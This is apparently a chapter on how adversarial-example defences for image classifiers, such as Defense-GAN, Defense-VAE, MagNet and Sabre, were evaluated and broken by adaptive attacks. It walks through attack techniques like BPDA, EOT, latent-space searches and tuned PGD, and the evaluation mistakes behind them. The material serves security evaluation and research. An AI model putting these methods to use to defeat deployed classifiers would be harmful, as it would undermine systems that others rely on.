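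It is not entirely clear which white-box attack the Defense-GAN designers ran. Their paper describes an attacker who computes gradients through both the classifier and the defence, and Athalye and colleagues took this to mean an attack on the unrolled loop. *Invert and Defend* (Lin, Samangouei and colleagues, 2019), a later paper by two of the three designers and two colleagues, suggests otherwise. It says that the Defense-GAN and PixelDefend papers either did not consider end-to-end attacks or did not succeed with them, and that it is "following these works" in computing attacks on the classifier alone, which would be an oblivious attack. The numbers fit a failed end-to-end attack better. An oblivious attack would make its FGSM images directly on classifier A, and these should do at least as much harm as images made on a substitute, but the white-box attack did much less. Either way, the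 white-box column does not measure what a competent white-box attacker could do.

The Carlini-Wagner results were another warning sign, since Defense-GAN kept between 91.6% and 98.9% accuracy on MNIST even though the attack had no size limit. Athalye and colleagues concluded from such results that unrolling breaks the gradients. Samangouei and colleagues also used weak attack settings, with 100 steps and the constant c fixed at 100, and even the undefended classifier A kept 14.1% accuracy under attack. They also reported the results without a distortion limit, so outsiders did not have the exact, refutable claim that requirement 3 asks for.

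### More steps, or better pictures?

Samangouei and colleagues argued that a longer projection makes the defence more robust. Under a white-box FGSM attack, classifier A scored 94.7% with 25 projection steps and 98.8% with 200. They attributed the gain to a longer loop being harder to unroll.

But 25 steps also produce poor copies of clean images. For another classifier, F, the designers reported that accuracy without an attack rose from 92.7% at 25 steps to 98.6% at 200, a larger gain than the one they credited to robustness. To separate robustness from better copying, they would have needed classifier A's clean accuracy at each number of steps, to check whether the gap between clean and attacked accuracy had narrowed.

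The black-box results for classifier F do allow this comparison. The gap was 13 points at 25 steps and 6.5 at 200, so a longer search helped at first. The gap then widened to almost 9 points at 1,600 steps, as accuracy under attack fell from its peak of 93.3% to 90.8%. The designers attribute this to a long search beginning to copy the adversarial noise as well as the digit. An intermediate number of steps therefore works best, which would be surprising if a longer search simply made attacks harder.

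### Searching inside the range

Athalye and colleagues first used reparameterisation, searching only among images that the generator could produce. They minimised

‖G(z) − x‖² + c · ℓ(G(z))

over the code z. This is the Carlini-Wagner attack with a code in place of the pixels. The gradient passes through the generator once instead of through 200 steps, so it neither vanishes nor explodes. The search took 50,000 steps and less than a minute per image, and it succeeded every time. The average change was only 1.46 times as large as for the undefended classifier.

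A perfect projection would return an adversarial image unchanged if the generator could produce that image exactly, so the idea behind Defense-GAN gives 0% robust accuracy. Such an image would also evade a detector that Samangouei and colleagues proposed, which flags images that the generator copies badly.

The actual defence still resisted, partly because its projection is imprecise. It starts from random codes, stops after 200 steps, and often ends at a slightly different image that the classifier gets right. The search fails easily. In the designers' own tests, classifier F recognised only about 70% of clean digits with one random start and 100 steps, compared with 98% with ten starts. A more accurate search might therefore have made Defense-GAN easier to attack.

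The second attack applied BPDA to the real projection and reduced accuracy on MNIST to 55%, with a root-mean-square change of at most 0.0051 per pixel.

BPDA works less well against this defence than against rounding. In the two-pixel generator example, suppose the classifier's loss rises by 3 for each unit of brightness in the first pixel and falls by 1 for each unit in the second. BPDA ignores the projection when it computes the gradient, so it changes the pixels in the ratio 3 to −1. But the projection replaces both pixels with their average, so only the average affects the loss. To raise the average by 0.1, BPDA changes the pixels by (0.3, −0.1), which has length 0.32. Adding 0.1 to both pixels has the same effect with a length of 0.14. BPDA still makes progress, but it uses more than twice as much of the allowed perturbation.

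Chen and colleagues measured this waste on Defense-GAN, using the simpler task of telling 3s from 5s. With codes of 32 numbers, BPDA needed an average ℓ2 change of 7.13 and their attack needed 5.57. With codes of eight numbers, when the generator copies images less accurately, BPDA needed 11.60 and their attack 5.76. They suspect BPDA did as well as it did in 2018 because Athalye and colleagues used a powerful generator with 128-number codes. They also found that many of the rebuilt images didn't look like digits. The latent space has "holes", codes that produce unnatural images, and an attacker can steer the projection into them. Even so, they judged the protection comparable to that of adversarial training.

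### The latent-space attack

Athalye and colleagues mention that Andrew Ilyas, Ajil Jalal and three others had developed a nearly identical defence at about the same time. Ilyas's team called the method Invert-and-Classify in their first preprint, from December 2017, and found the Defense-GAN submission online while writing the preprint.

Ilyas's team tried hard to break its own system. Unrolling failed because the projection took more than 2,000 steps. The team then trained a substitute for the whole system, and later a substitute for the projection alone, but examples made on these seldom fooled the real thing. So the team asked whether the generator's range contains two almost identical images that the classifier labels differently. The search is

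maximise over z and z′: ‖C(G(z)) − C(G(z′))‖², subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖² ≤ η²

where C gives the classifier's probabilities and η is now a limit on distance. To enforce the limit, the algorithm adds a penalty for exceeding it and adjusts the weight of the penalty as the search goes on. The team called the attack "overpowered". The attacker chooses both images freely, whereas an ordinary attacker has to start from a given photograph. The search also never touches the projection.

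The team tested it on a classifier that labels celebrity photographs as male or female. After 10,000 steps, 93% of the pairs met the distance limit, and the classifier gave different labels to the two images in 57% of those. But no pair fooled the complete system. The team blamed the imprecise projection, which also hindered Athalye and colleagues two months later.

To attack a particular real image x with label y, the attacker fixes one side of the pair at x, or at the generator's closest copy of it, and searches for a single code:

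maximise over z: L(C(G(z)), y), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖² ≤ η²

L is the classifier's loss. This resembles the first attack by Athalye and colleagues, but theirs looks for the smallest change that works, so it tends to stop just past the classifier's boundary, where a slight error in the projection can undo it. Maximising the loss within a fixed distance pushes the image as far past the boundary as that distance allows, so the wrong label is more likely to survive. That can't be the whole explanation, since the 2017 pairs also came from a maximisation and failed, though under a tight limit of 0.0002 in average squared difference per colour value.

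In the July 2019 version of the paper, the latent-space attack reduces Defense-GAN's accuracy to 3%, or 5% with the original settings.

### Training on the pairs

Ilyas's team also used the search to strengthen its defence. Suppose every clean image lies within η of the range, the attacker can move it by at most ε, and projection always finds the nearest image in the range. The clean image x then has a projection G(z) within η. The altered image x′ is within ε of x, and therefore within η + ε of G(z). Its projection G(z′) can't be further from x′ than G(z) is, so the two projections are at most 2η + 2ε apart. If any two images in the range within that distance of each other get the same label, no attack limited to ε can change the answer.

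This comes much closer to a security proof than the lemma about the generator's optimum, because it includes an attacker and a classifier. It still depends on a perfect projection and on a claim about all pairs, which nobody can verify by searching for bad ones. The later version of the paper trains the classifier on the pairs that the search finds, using 2η + 2ε as the distance limit, a combination known as the robust manifold defence.

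In the first experiments, training on such pairs reduced the share with different labels from 57% to 22%. In the later version, the latent-space attack reduced the original system's accuracy on the celebrity photographs from 84% to 0%. The system with the retrained classifier kept 90%, the same as on unaltered photographs, so the attack apparently had no effect. PGD with a budget of 0.1 reduced the retrained system's accuracy to 75%. The two attacks work under different limits, but when an attack designed for a defence does less harm than a standard one, someone should find out why before counting the result in the defence's favour.

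### Three months or twenty-one

The main events were:

- *Autumn 2017:* The anonymous Defense-GAN submission becomes public on OpenReview, the website that ICLR uses for peer review.
- *December 2017:* Ilyas's team posts its preprint, with the search over pairs.
- *February 2018:* Athalye and colleagues publish their attacks and report 55% accuracy.
- *30 April 2018:* The conference opens in Vancouver, where Samangouei and colleagues present Defense-GAN as a poster.
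- *May 2018:* They post the paper as a preprint. It still calls the defence effective against white-box attacks and does not mention the February attack.
- *July 2019:* The latent-space attack reduces accuracy to 3%.

By the cryptographers' convention, Defense-GAN was broken in February 2018, about three months after outsiders could first read about it. People at the conference saw it similarly. *Our key takeaways ICLR 2018* (2018), a report by RBC Borealis, a Canadian bank's research laboratory, counts seven of eight defence papers as broken before the conference began, a total that must include Defense-GAN.

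The designers could have noticed the problem earlier just by comparing their white-box and black-box tables and asking why extra knowledge made the attacker weaker. This would have exposed the faulty test and roughly halved the accuracy claimed on Fashion-MNIST. It would not have exposed the full weakness on MNIST, where accuracy remained at least 88% under the black-box attacks.

Requirement 2 would have taken Defense-GAN's designers further. The straight-through trick behind BPDA was already known, and the search over codes needed only their generator and the Carlini-Wagner loss. At 0.7 seconds per projection, 1,000 steps of BPDA on each of 100 digits would have taken about 19 hours on one graphics card. A determined designer could probably have reached about 55% before submitting.

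Expecting 3% would have been unreasonable. In December 2017, Ilyas's team had a similar defence, a reason to break it and the basic formula, but its attack still failed on the complete system. Athalye and colleagues, who broke six other defences in the same paper, stopped at 55%. The complete break came about 21 months after the submission. A designer who had followed the code search honestly in 2017 would have found that the principle was unsound even though the program still gave right answers, and might well have published the defence with a warning.

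The designers later changed their methods. In November 2019, Lin and colleagues acknowledged that defences of this kind benefit from obfuscated gradients. They tested a faster successor with end-to-end attacks, including BPDA, and reported that it withstood BPDA better than Defense-GAN did. In 2020, Chen and colleagues showed that BPDA overestimates the robustness of such defences.

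## Defense-VAE

Defense-GAN's 200-step search made it slow and its gradients hard to follow. *Defense-VAE* (Li and Ji, 2018) replaced the search with a single pass through a neural network. The new defence ran about 50 times faster and, in Li and Ji's tests, was usually more accurate. It also gave attackers an ordinary gradient to follow again, which Li and Ji apparently never used in their tests.

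### Training on attacked and clean pairs

A variational autoencoder, or VAE, consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a short code, and a decoder, which turns the code back into an image. The encoder gives a mean and a spread for each of the code's 128 numbers, and the system draws the code at random from that range. An ordinary VAE learns to reproduce its input, including anything an attacker has added. Li and Ji instead gave theirs an attacked image, x̂ = x + δ, and trained it to return the clean image x. The loss is

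L = −E[ log p(x | z) ] + D( q(z | x̂) ‖ p(z) )

Here q(z | x̂) is the distribution of codes that the encoder produces for the attacked image, and E is the average over codes drawn from it. The first term grows as the decoder's output becomes less like the clean image. In the second term, D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the distribution of codes is from a standard bell curve, p(z).

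For each clean training image, Li and Ji made twelve attacked copies, using four settings each of FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and RAND-FGSM, which takes a small random step before the FGSM step. They tested three versions of the defence:

- *Defense-VAE* puts the trained VAE in front of an unchanged classifier.
- *Defense-VAE-REC* also retrains the classifier on the VAE's reconstructions.
- *Defense-VAE-E2E* then trains both networks together, adding a multiple of the classifier's own loss to the formula above.

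The table gives accuracy under attack, averaged over several classifiers.

| Test, as Li and Ji label it | Defense-VAE | REC | E2E | Defense-GAN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, white-box | 94.90% | 96.13% | 97.61% | 97.39% |
| Fashion-MNIST, white-box | 79.24% | 84.50% | 86.31% | 82.55% |
| CIFAR-10, white-box | 44.27% | 48.79% | 50.43% | 41.01% |
| MNIST, black-box | 97.63% | 97.81% | 98.27% | 91.71% |
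| Fashion-MNIST, black-box | 76.81% | 80.47% | 80.91% | 49.07% |

Defense-VAE rebuilt 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images in 9.03 seconds, compared with 441.81 seconds for Defense-GAN. Li and Ji concluded that Defense-VAE was "widely deployable in real-time security-sensitive systems".

### Attacks on the classifier alone

Li and Ji describe training a classifier, attacking it, and training the VAE on the resulting images, but they never describe computing a gradient through the VAE. They must have made the attacked training images using the classifier alone, because the VAE did not exist yet, and nothing suggests that they made the test images differently. Their black-box attack seems to have ignored the defence too, since they trained its substitute network on labels from the classifier rather than from the whole system.

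In the terms used here, these are oblivious attacks. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) calls them "preprocessor-blind" and treats them as a special case of black-box attacks on a substitute model, where the substitute is the undefended classifier.

Some of the accuracies look odd for attacks on the deployed system. On Fashion-MNIST, classifier B labelled 71.62% of clean images correctly without any defence, but 73.66% of the black-box attacker's images correctly with the VAE in front of it. The Carlini-Wagner attack was also weak, leaving undefended classifiers with up to 18.74% accuracy.

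The comparison with earlier defences may also be unfair, because Li and Ji copied most of the figures for those defences from the Defense-GAN paper. If Samangouei and colleagues did compute gradients through MagNet, its 19.1% accuracy (classifier A on MNIST, under FGSM) was measured against an attacker who knew about the defence, while Defense-VAE's 98.29% was measured against one who didn't.

One result resembles gradient masking. On Fashion-MNIST, classifier A with Defense-VAE kept 86.9% accuracy under "white-box" FGSM but only 76.97% when the adversarial images came from substitute E. The likelier explanation is that the VAE had trained on FGSM images made on classifier A but not on images made on another network.

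### A gradient that nobody followed

Defense-VAE does not mask its gradient, because standard software can differentiate through the ten or so ordinary network layers it puts in front of the classifier. Li and Ji trained the E2E version by backpropagating the classifier's loss through the decoder and the encoder to adjust the weights of both. An attacker needs to do the same computation and continue it back to the pixels. The latent code is drawn at random, but this is a minor obstacle that EOT can handle.

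Some researchers count Defense-VAE as a case of obfuscated gradients. Morlock and Wang (2020), in *MAD-VAE*, argue that adding a generative model makes the combined network deeper, so that gradients vanish or explode. This is plausible for 200 unrolled search steps but much less so for ten layers. Joint training raised accuracy by about four points in Li and Ji's example, so the gradients were evidently usable.

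A two-pixel example shows how a defence can pass an oblivious test and fail an end-to-end one. Suppose the second pixel is 0.5 in every clean image, and take the clean image (0.6, 0.5). The classifier labels it correctly as long as its score, the first pixel minus a tenth of the second, exceeds 0.45. The clean image scores 0.55. With a budget of 0.2, FGSM on the classifier lowers the first pixel and raises the second, giving (0.4, 0.7). This scores 0.33, so the classifier gets it wrong.

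A denoiser trained on such pairs could learn to reset the second pixel to 0.5 and add whatever it removed to the first. This turns (0.4, 0.7) back into (0.6, 0.5) and leaves clean images alone, so the oblivious attack always fails. But the first output pixel depends on the sum of both input pixels, so an attacker who differentiates through the denoiser will lower both. The denoiser then turns (0.4, 0.3) into (0.2, 0.5), which doubles the attacker's change to the first pixel and gives a score of 0.15.

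### The warning in Li and Ji's own results

Li and Ji expected people to invent new attacks after the defence was in use, so they tested it on attacks left out of its training. These results are for the REC version on Fashion-MNIST:

| Classifier | Carlini-Wagner attack in training | Left out | Left out, DeepFool added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 86.99% | 43.48% | 85.06% |
| B | 73.69% | 34.52% | 71.64% |
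| C | 87.47% | 44.45% | 85.22% |
| D | 86.21% | 30.77% | 84.69% |

Leaving either FGSM or RAND-FGSM out of training lowered accuracy by less than two points, but the two attacks are so similar that training on one largely prepares the VAE for the other. No other training attack was that similar to Carlini-Wagner, and leaving it out cut accuracy by half or more, even though the attack was computed without taking the VAE into account.

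As a remedy, Li and Ji added DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest boundary between labels, because its changes resemble those of the Carlini-Wagner attack. This recovered most of the loss. The remedy works only if the defender can guess what the next attack will look like, but an adaptive attacker chooses the attack after seeing the defence. *MagNet* (2017) avoided training on attacks altogether, and noted that in adversarial training it is "hard to reason about what attacks to train on".

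### Three similar defences had already fallen

Besides its autoencoder, MagNet has detectors that reject suspicious images. Its designers claimed security against an attacker who knows the classifier and knows that MagNet is in use, but doesn't know MagNet's weights. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (Carlini and Wagner, November 2017) reports an attack under those conditions. Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders of their own, searched for images that fooled all of these copies, and submitted those images to the real MagNet. The attack produced the chosen wrong label 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. Compared with attacking an undefended network, the average ℓ2 change rose only from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

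Even an oblivious attack can beat MagNet. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes one that uses the ℓ1 distance, the sum of all the pixel changes, and succeeds where the Carlini-Wagner attack fails.

APE-GAN, which Carlini and Wagner broke in the same paper, is closer to Defense-VAE because its designers trained a network to clean up FGSM images. Carlini and Wagner ran their standard attack through the cleaning network and the classifier together, and it succeeded every time. On MNIST, the average change needed to fool the classifier rose only from 2.04 to 2.17. As in the two-pixel example, cleaning amplified the changes, and the attacked images' average distance from the originals grew from 4.3 to 5.8. Carlini and Wagner advised anyone proposing a defence to try adaptive white-box attacks before claiming robustness.

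The third case was a learned denoiser that Liao and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR 2018. They acknowledged that their "white-box" attacks were oblivious by Carlini and Wagner's definition, meaning that the attacker did not know about the defence. In *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, Athalye and Carlini applied unmodified PGD to the denoiser and classifier together. Accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, and the attack could produce any wrong label they chose. They argued that any serious attacker would consider that a defence might be present.

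Li and Ji's preprint lists 34 references, including MagNet, Defense-GAN and the original Carlini-Wagner attack. It does not cite either of the two papers on broken defences or the February 2018 study of obfuscated gradients.

### How far Defense-VAE would fall

Nobody seems to have published an end-to-end attack on Defense-VAE. The best guide is an independent test of the CVPR denoiser on MNIST, in *Purifying Adversarial Perturbation with Adversarially Trained Auto-encoders* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2019). Accuracy with the denoiser was 98.3% on clean digits, but under end-to-end attacks it fell to 57.1% against FGSM, 1.3% against PGD and 0% against the Carlini-Wagner attack. Defense-VAE forces each image through a narrower code, which might help somewhat, but a similar collapse seems likely.

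Li and colleagues also trained an autoencoder on PGD attacks computed through the whole system, making new attacks as the autoencoder changed. It kept 94.8% accuracy under PGD and 82.7% under the Carlini-Wagner attack, though the second figure is suspiciously high for an attack with no size limit. Still, the gap between 1.3% and 94.8% under the same PGD attack suggests that an autoencoder can be a reasonable defence if it is trained against attackers who know about it.

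Morlock and Wang ran the only published test aimed at Defense-VAE's internals. They rebuilt the defence from its description and applied the latent-space attack that had reduced Defense-GAN to 3% accuracy. They attacked each digit with several versions, each allowing a different amount of noise in the reconstruction. Defense-VAE correctly labelled 44.43% of all the attacked images, and 33.5% of the digits under every version. A plain VAE, trained only to copy its input, scored 30.78% and 19.9% on the same measures.

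Morlock and Wang doubted these figures. The attack had changed some digits so much that a person would read them as different digits, so the classifier's "wrong" answer was arguably right. In their example the ℓ2 change was 3.82, compared with the average of 2.25 that Carlini and Wagner needed against MagNet. The true robust accuracy could therefore be higher than 33.5% if the attack were limited to smaller changes. Morlock and Wang may also have had a motive for doubting the figures, since all three of their improved versions did worse than the original under this attack. The true accuracy could also be lower than 33.5%, because the attack searches only among images the decoder can produce, and an end-to-end attacker doesn't need that restriction.

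### Other VAE purifiers

Several similar defences appeared within months. Luo and Pfister's *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder* (2018) came out the same month as Defense-VAE and argued that randomness made their VAE harder to attack. Athalye and colleagues had defeated several randomised defences ten months earlier.

PuVAE (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2019) rebuilds each image once for each of the ten possible labels and passes the closest copy to the classifier. Hwang and colleagues reported that it ran about 130 times as fast as Defense-GAN and, for one MNIST classifier, gave accuracies of 81% to 92%. They also made their adversarial examples on the classifier and reported no end-to-end attack. Choosing the closest copy has no useful gradient, but an attacker could differentiate through the chosen copy.

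Kyatham, Mishra and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Inference with Latent Space Quantization for Adversarial Resilience*, were more careful, reporting attacks on the classifier separately from attacks on the whole system. Their VAE rounds every number in the latent code to +1 or −1, which they said makes a gradient attack on the defence "impossible", so they used BPDA with a smooth approximation of the rounding. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy was 67% to 77% under FGSM attacks computed on the classifier alone and 57.41% under those computed on the whole system. FGSM takes only one step and was the only attack they reported on the whole system, so even 57.41% probably overstates its robustness.

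The older mistake also returned four years after BPDA, when *Towards Adversarial Purification using Denoising AutoEncoders* (2022) listed the lack of a gradient as an advantage of its purifier.

### Which requirements would have exposed it

Requirement 2 would have exposed the weakness with tools that already existed. Attackers needed a substitute for the gradient to break PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, but the Carlini-Wagner attack of 2016 or PGD of 2017 should work on Defense-VAE without modification. Li and Ji's VAE takes about nine milliseconds per image. If a gradient step takes three times as long, 100 steps of PGD on 1,000 images would take about 45 minutes.

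Requirement 3 could have revealed the problem without an experiment. Li and Ji wrote "white-box" where a precise claim would have said that the attacker knows the classifier but doesn't know that a VAE is in front of it. Liao and colleagues had admitted roughly that about their denoiser, which let readers judge what the result was worth.

The design and code were public, as requirement 1 specifies, but the simulated attacker did not use them. Requirement 4 would have added little, because the loss measures how well the VAE restores images altered by attacks chosen in advance, and nobody knew how to turn that into a guarantee against new attacks.

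Requirement 5 was not met in practice. Researchers get little credit for breaking a fourth defence of a kind that has already been broken three times, whereas a cryptographer who breaks a NIST candidate may eliminate a rival. Morlock and Wang tested Defense-VAE more than a year after the preprint, while trying to improve it.

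## Defences broken although their authors had tried adaptive attacks

In response to the failed defences, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses* (Carlini, 2018) advised designers, above all, to ask what attack could defeat their finished defence and then try that attack. Carlini compared testing only against earlier attacks to defending a cipher that moves every letter forward 13 places by moving them 14 places instead, which stops the old attack but makes the cipher no better.

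Machine-learning researchers largely adopted requirement 2, that designers test their own defences with adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defences tested this way by their designers rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. Broken defences still did not become rare at the leading conferences, which suggests that the requirement is not enough by itself. This evidence is rough, because attack tools also improved over the same years.

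### Thirteen defences from three conferences

Tramèr and colleagues chose thirteen peer-reviewed defences from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, each illustrating a distinct idea. Where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they kept only one. They reported on every defence they had selected and broke all thirteen. The designers of twelve confirmed the results. Because the study selected for variety, we can't infer from this result what share of all published defences would have been broken. By the study's own account, three of the thirteen papers contained no explicit test against adaptive attacks.

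The designers who did try adaptive attacks made different mistakes, and some handled randomness badly. Mixup Inference blends each incoming image with other images and averages the classifier's scores. Its designers ran PGD several times and averaged the resulting images, but each run had followed an unreliable gradient, and averaging failed attacks rarely produces a good one. Tramèr and colleagues included the blending in their PGD attack and averaged the gradient over many blends at each step. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from about 57% to 43.9%.

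Other evaluations used an adaptive attack with the wrong goal. The detector in The Odds are Odd adds noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's scores change in an unusual way. PGD tends to produce images that the classifier is too sure about, and the Carlini-Wagner attack produces images so close to a boundary that noise changes their label. In both cases, the scores respond abnormally to noise. The detector's designers tested it against PGD combined with EOT, which made the images withstand noise but left the classifier overconfident, and reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead altered each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class, and the detector caught between 10% and 17%. When they also used EOT, it caught none.

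Turning a Weakness into a Strength, which proposed a third defence, tested it with a custom version of PGD that omitted the sign function. The designers later said this was intentional. When the classifier was confident, the gradient was often below 10⁻⁵, so the attack hardly changed the image. PGD succeeded 8.5% of the time with one loss function and over 32% with another, a warning sign because the usual difference is a few points. Tramèr and colleagues reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0%, and the defence detected none of their adversarial images.

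### k-Winners-Take-All, which masks gradients on purpose

In a k-Winners-Take-All network, each layer keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (5, 3, 2.9, 1) become (5, 3, 0, 0). If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 3.1, the result is (5, 0, 3.1, 0). The version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked keeps a tenth of the values in each layer, so small changes to an image cause many such jumps. The gradient at one point is therefore of little use for predicting the loss a short distance away.

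The designers reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 when they combined the method with adversarial training, and 13.1% without it. They knew that gradient attacks would struggle, so they also tried adversarial examples made on a separately trained copy of the network, which they called "the strongest black-box attack". Tramèr and colleagues went from a first reading to a working attack as follows:

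1. They doubted that claim. Transferred examples usually fool the target less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% accuracy. The designers had not tried attacks that query the defended network directly without using gradients. They had also stopped PGD after 20 to 40 steps.
2. They ran PGD for 400 steps. The loss jumped about, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by luck.
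3. They plotted the loss along a random direction from a clean image. Even within a change of 0.1%, it consisted of plateaus with sudden jumps between them. A gradient describes the plateau and misses the jumps.
4. They estimated the slope over a wider area, using 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step. After 100 steps accuracy was 0.16% with adversarial training and 0% without.

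This takes about two million queries per image, but researchers had already published attacks that estimate gradients from queries in 2017 and 2018, before k-Winners-Take-All appeared at ICLR in 2020. The defence also weakened adversarial training, because the jumps prevented the attack used during training from reliably finding adversarial examples. Adversarial training alone keeps over 40% accuracy at this budget on the same type of network.

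### Ensemble Diversity, which masks nothing

Ensemble Diversity averages the predictions of several networks trained to score the wrong labels differently from one another. Given a picture of a cat, one network might rank "dog" second and another "frog", so a change that pushes the first network towards "dog" should affect the second less. The designers reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against perturbations with an ℓ∞ norm of at most 0.01.

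Tramèr and colleagues saw nothing in this training that would spoil the gradients, so ordinary attacks should have worked. They also noticed two odd results. The ensemble scored 30.4% at a budget of 0.02, while a leading adversarially trained network scored 27.8%, and the paper's main text did not comment on this. PGD was also less effective than the basic iterative method, which is the same attack started from the original image instead of a random point.

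Both results suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. The designers had used ten steps, each a tenth of the budget. Ten such steps can just carry a pixel from its original value to the limit. But if PGD happens to start the pixel at the opposite limit, ten steps only bring it back to where it began, which may explain why PGD did worse. Tramèr and colleagues then changed the settings one after another:

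| Change to the attack | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Designers' settings | 48% |
| Step size tripled | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three attempts per image | 7% |
| Second attack added | 5% |
| Second attack repeated | 0% |

The second attack starts from a heavily altered, misclassified image and moves along the boundary between labels towards the original. This attack didn't exist when the defence was first published, but the designers could have reached 7% by changing the step size, number of steps and number of attempts in the attack they already had.

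### No single attack would have been enough

Longer runs of PGD broke Ensemble Diversity but not k-Winners-Take-All. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences, and that copying an attack from an earlier paper is therefore a poor test.

Their work on another defence, Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, supports this. The network's largest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200, which reminded them of defensive distillation. Dividing the scores by a constant, which had worked against that defence, only lowered accuracy from 24% to 18%. They then looked at how the network chooses a label, which is by computing features from the image and finding the nearest of several fixed target points. Steering the features towards the target points of wrong labels lowered accuracy to under 0.5%.

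They also offer an informal theorem that for any attack, someone can build a weak defence that stops it. This is true, but it doesn't show how often designers build such a defence by accident. A comparison with AutoAttack, an automated suite of attacks, is better evidence. Its creators had tested it on four of the same defences, and on two of them it succeeded only partly, while the hand-made attacks succeeded completely.

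Requirement 2 therefore can't be a list of attacks to run. Reviewers can easily check whether a paper contains an adaptive attack, but judging whether it was a good one takes much of the skill needed to design one. But Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were consistently simpler than the designers' own. They spent most of their effort finding out why an attack had failed. The designers of these defences were therefore in a much better position than SIKE's designers to find the attacks themselves.

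### Sabre and its four versions

Sabre is the defence mentioned earlier that IEEE S&P accepted in 2024. It filters noise out of an image before passing it to an adversarially trained classifier. Its designers claimed that on CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the best attacks succeeded 11% of the time against Sabre and 29% of the time against the best earlier defence. They also wrote that Sabre was about as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones.

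Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, points out that some of Sabre's published figures were impossible. Sabre's reported accuracy was 92.66% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image into the same flat grey. On a spoken-command dataset, reported accuracy rose from 83.57% without an attack to 95.68% under 20 steps of PGD. Carlini gave GPT-4 a screenshot of the paper and the 2019 evaluation checklist, and it identified both problems.

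The cause was a mistake in the test code. The designers had wrapped the filter in BPDA although it already had a usable gradient. BPDA replaced this with a worse one, so a tool for getting round masked gradients was masking them. Over the next month Carlini and the designers exchanged fixes:

- *First version:* Carlini removed the BPDA wrapper, a change to one line. Accuracy fell to 0% on MNIST and CIFAR-10.
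- *Second version:* The designers added a rounding step with a supposedly smooth gradient, which in fact pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. Carlini put BPDA around that step, and attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded every time. On MNIST they succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 13% in earlier work for rounding alone. Carlini published both breaks on 6 May.
- *Third version, 24 to 27 May:* Another rounding step made the gradient exactly zero. Carlini removed it while computing the attack and restored it for the test. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0%, on the day the designers finished the release.
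- *Fourth version, 4 June:* The designers took out all the rounding. PGD now raised accuracy to 100%, so Carlini reversed the direction of its steps, and accuracy fell to 4%.

The designers replied that by "adaptive attack" they had meant choosing the most effective of several existing attacks for each image. They considered attacks designed for Sabre outside the paper's scope. They accepted that a budget of 0.5 should in theory defeat any classifier, but answered that an attack might not find the right changes, which is a fair description of what had gone wrong with the measurement.

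Sabre was therefore never tested with an adaptive attack in the usual sense. A rule gives little protection when authors can satisfy it by using the right term and reviewers don't check, as happened with Sabre. Carlini counts Sabre as the second defence in two years that this conference accepted despite clear signs of a flawed evaluation.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

A more careful defence from 2024 was also broken. Ensemble everything everywhere makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of one network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax, which limits the influence of any one layer or label. Its designers tested it with AutoAttack. They also showed that an attack with no size limit could give a blank image recognisable features of a cat, which suggested that the gradients were sound.

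Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with the designers' code and built up an attack in stages. These are the accuracies on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Computed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
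| EOT added | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More steps, more averaging, a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

The largest drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax while computing the attack, much as Carlini removed the rounding from Sabre. Every technique in the table was several years old. The cat-like features, though real, didn't imply robustness. ME-Net, an earlier defence, also had interpretable gradients and only modest robustness.

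The attackers also made a mistake in an earlier version of their report, where a bug allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. Stanislav Fort, one of the defence's two designers, found the bug. The corrected attack still refuted the original claim, but the episode resembles the false attack on HAWK in June 2026. Zhang and colleagues now save the finished images to disk and check them with a separate program.

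### Cases from 2025 and 2026

Some designers still test against attackers who don't know about the defence. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) protects CLIP, a model that matches images with text, by altering each incoming image. In its tests, the attacker has CLIP's weights but no access to that step, so the attack is oblivious to the defence.

AAA-sine, a defence from 2022, distorts the scores that a classifier returns to mislead attackers who can only query it. Its designers claimed it was robust to adaptive attacks. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes an attack that first tries to lower the returned loss and, when it gets stuck, switches to raising it. This cut accuracy from 61.7% to 41.5%. The attack appeared about four years after the defence, and it came from researchers who stood to gain from it because they were proposing a rival defence.

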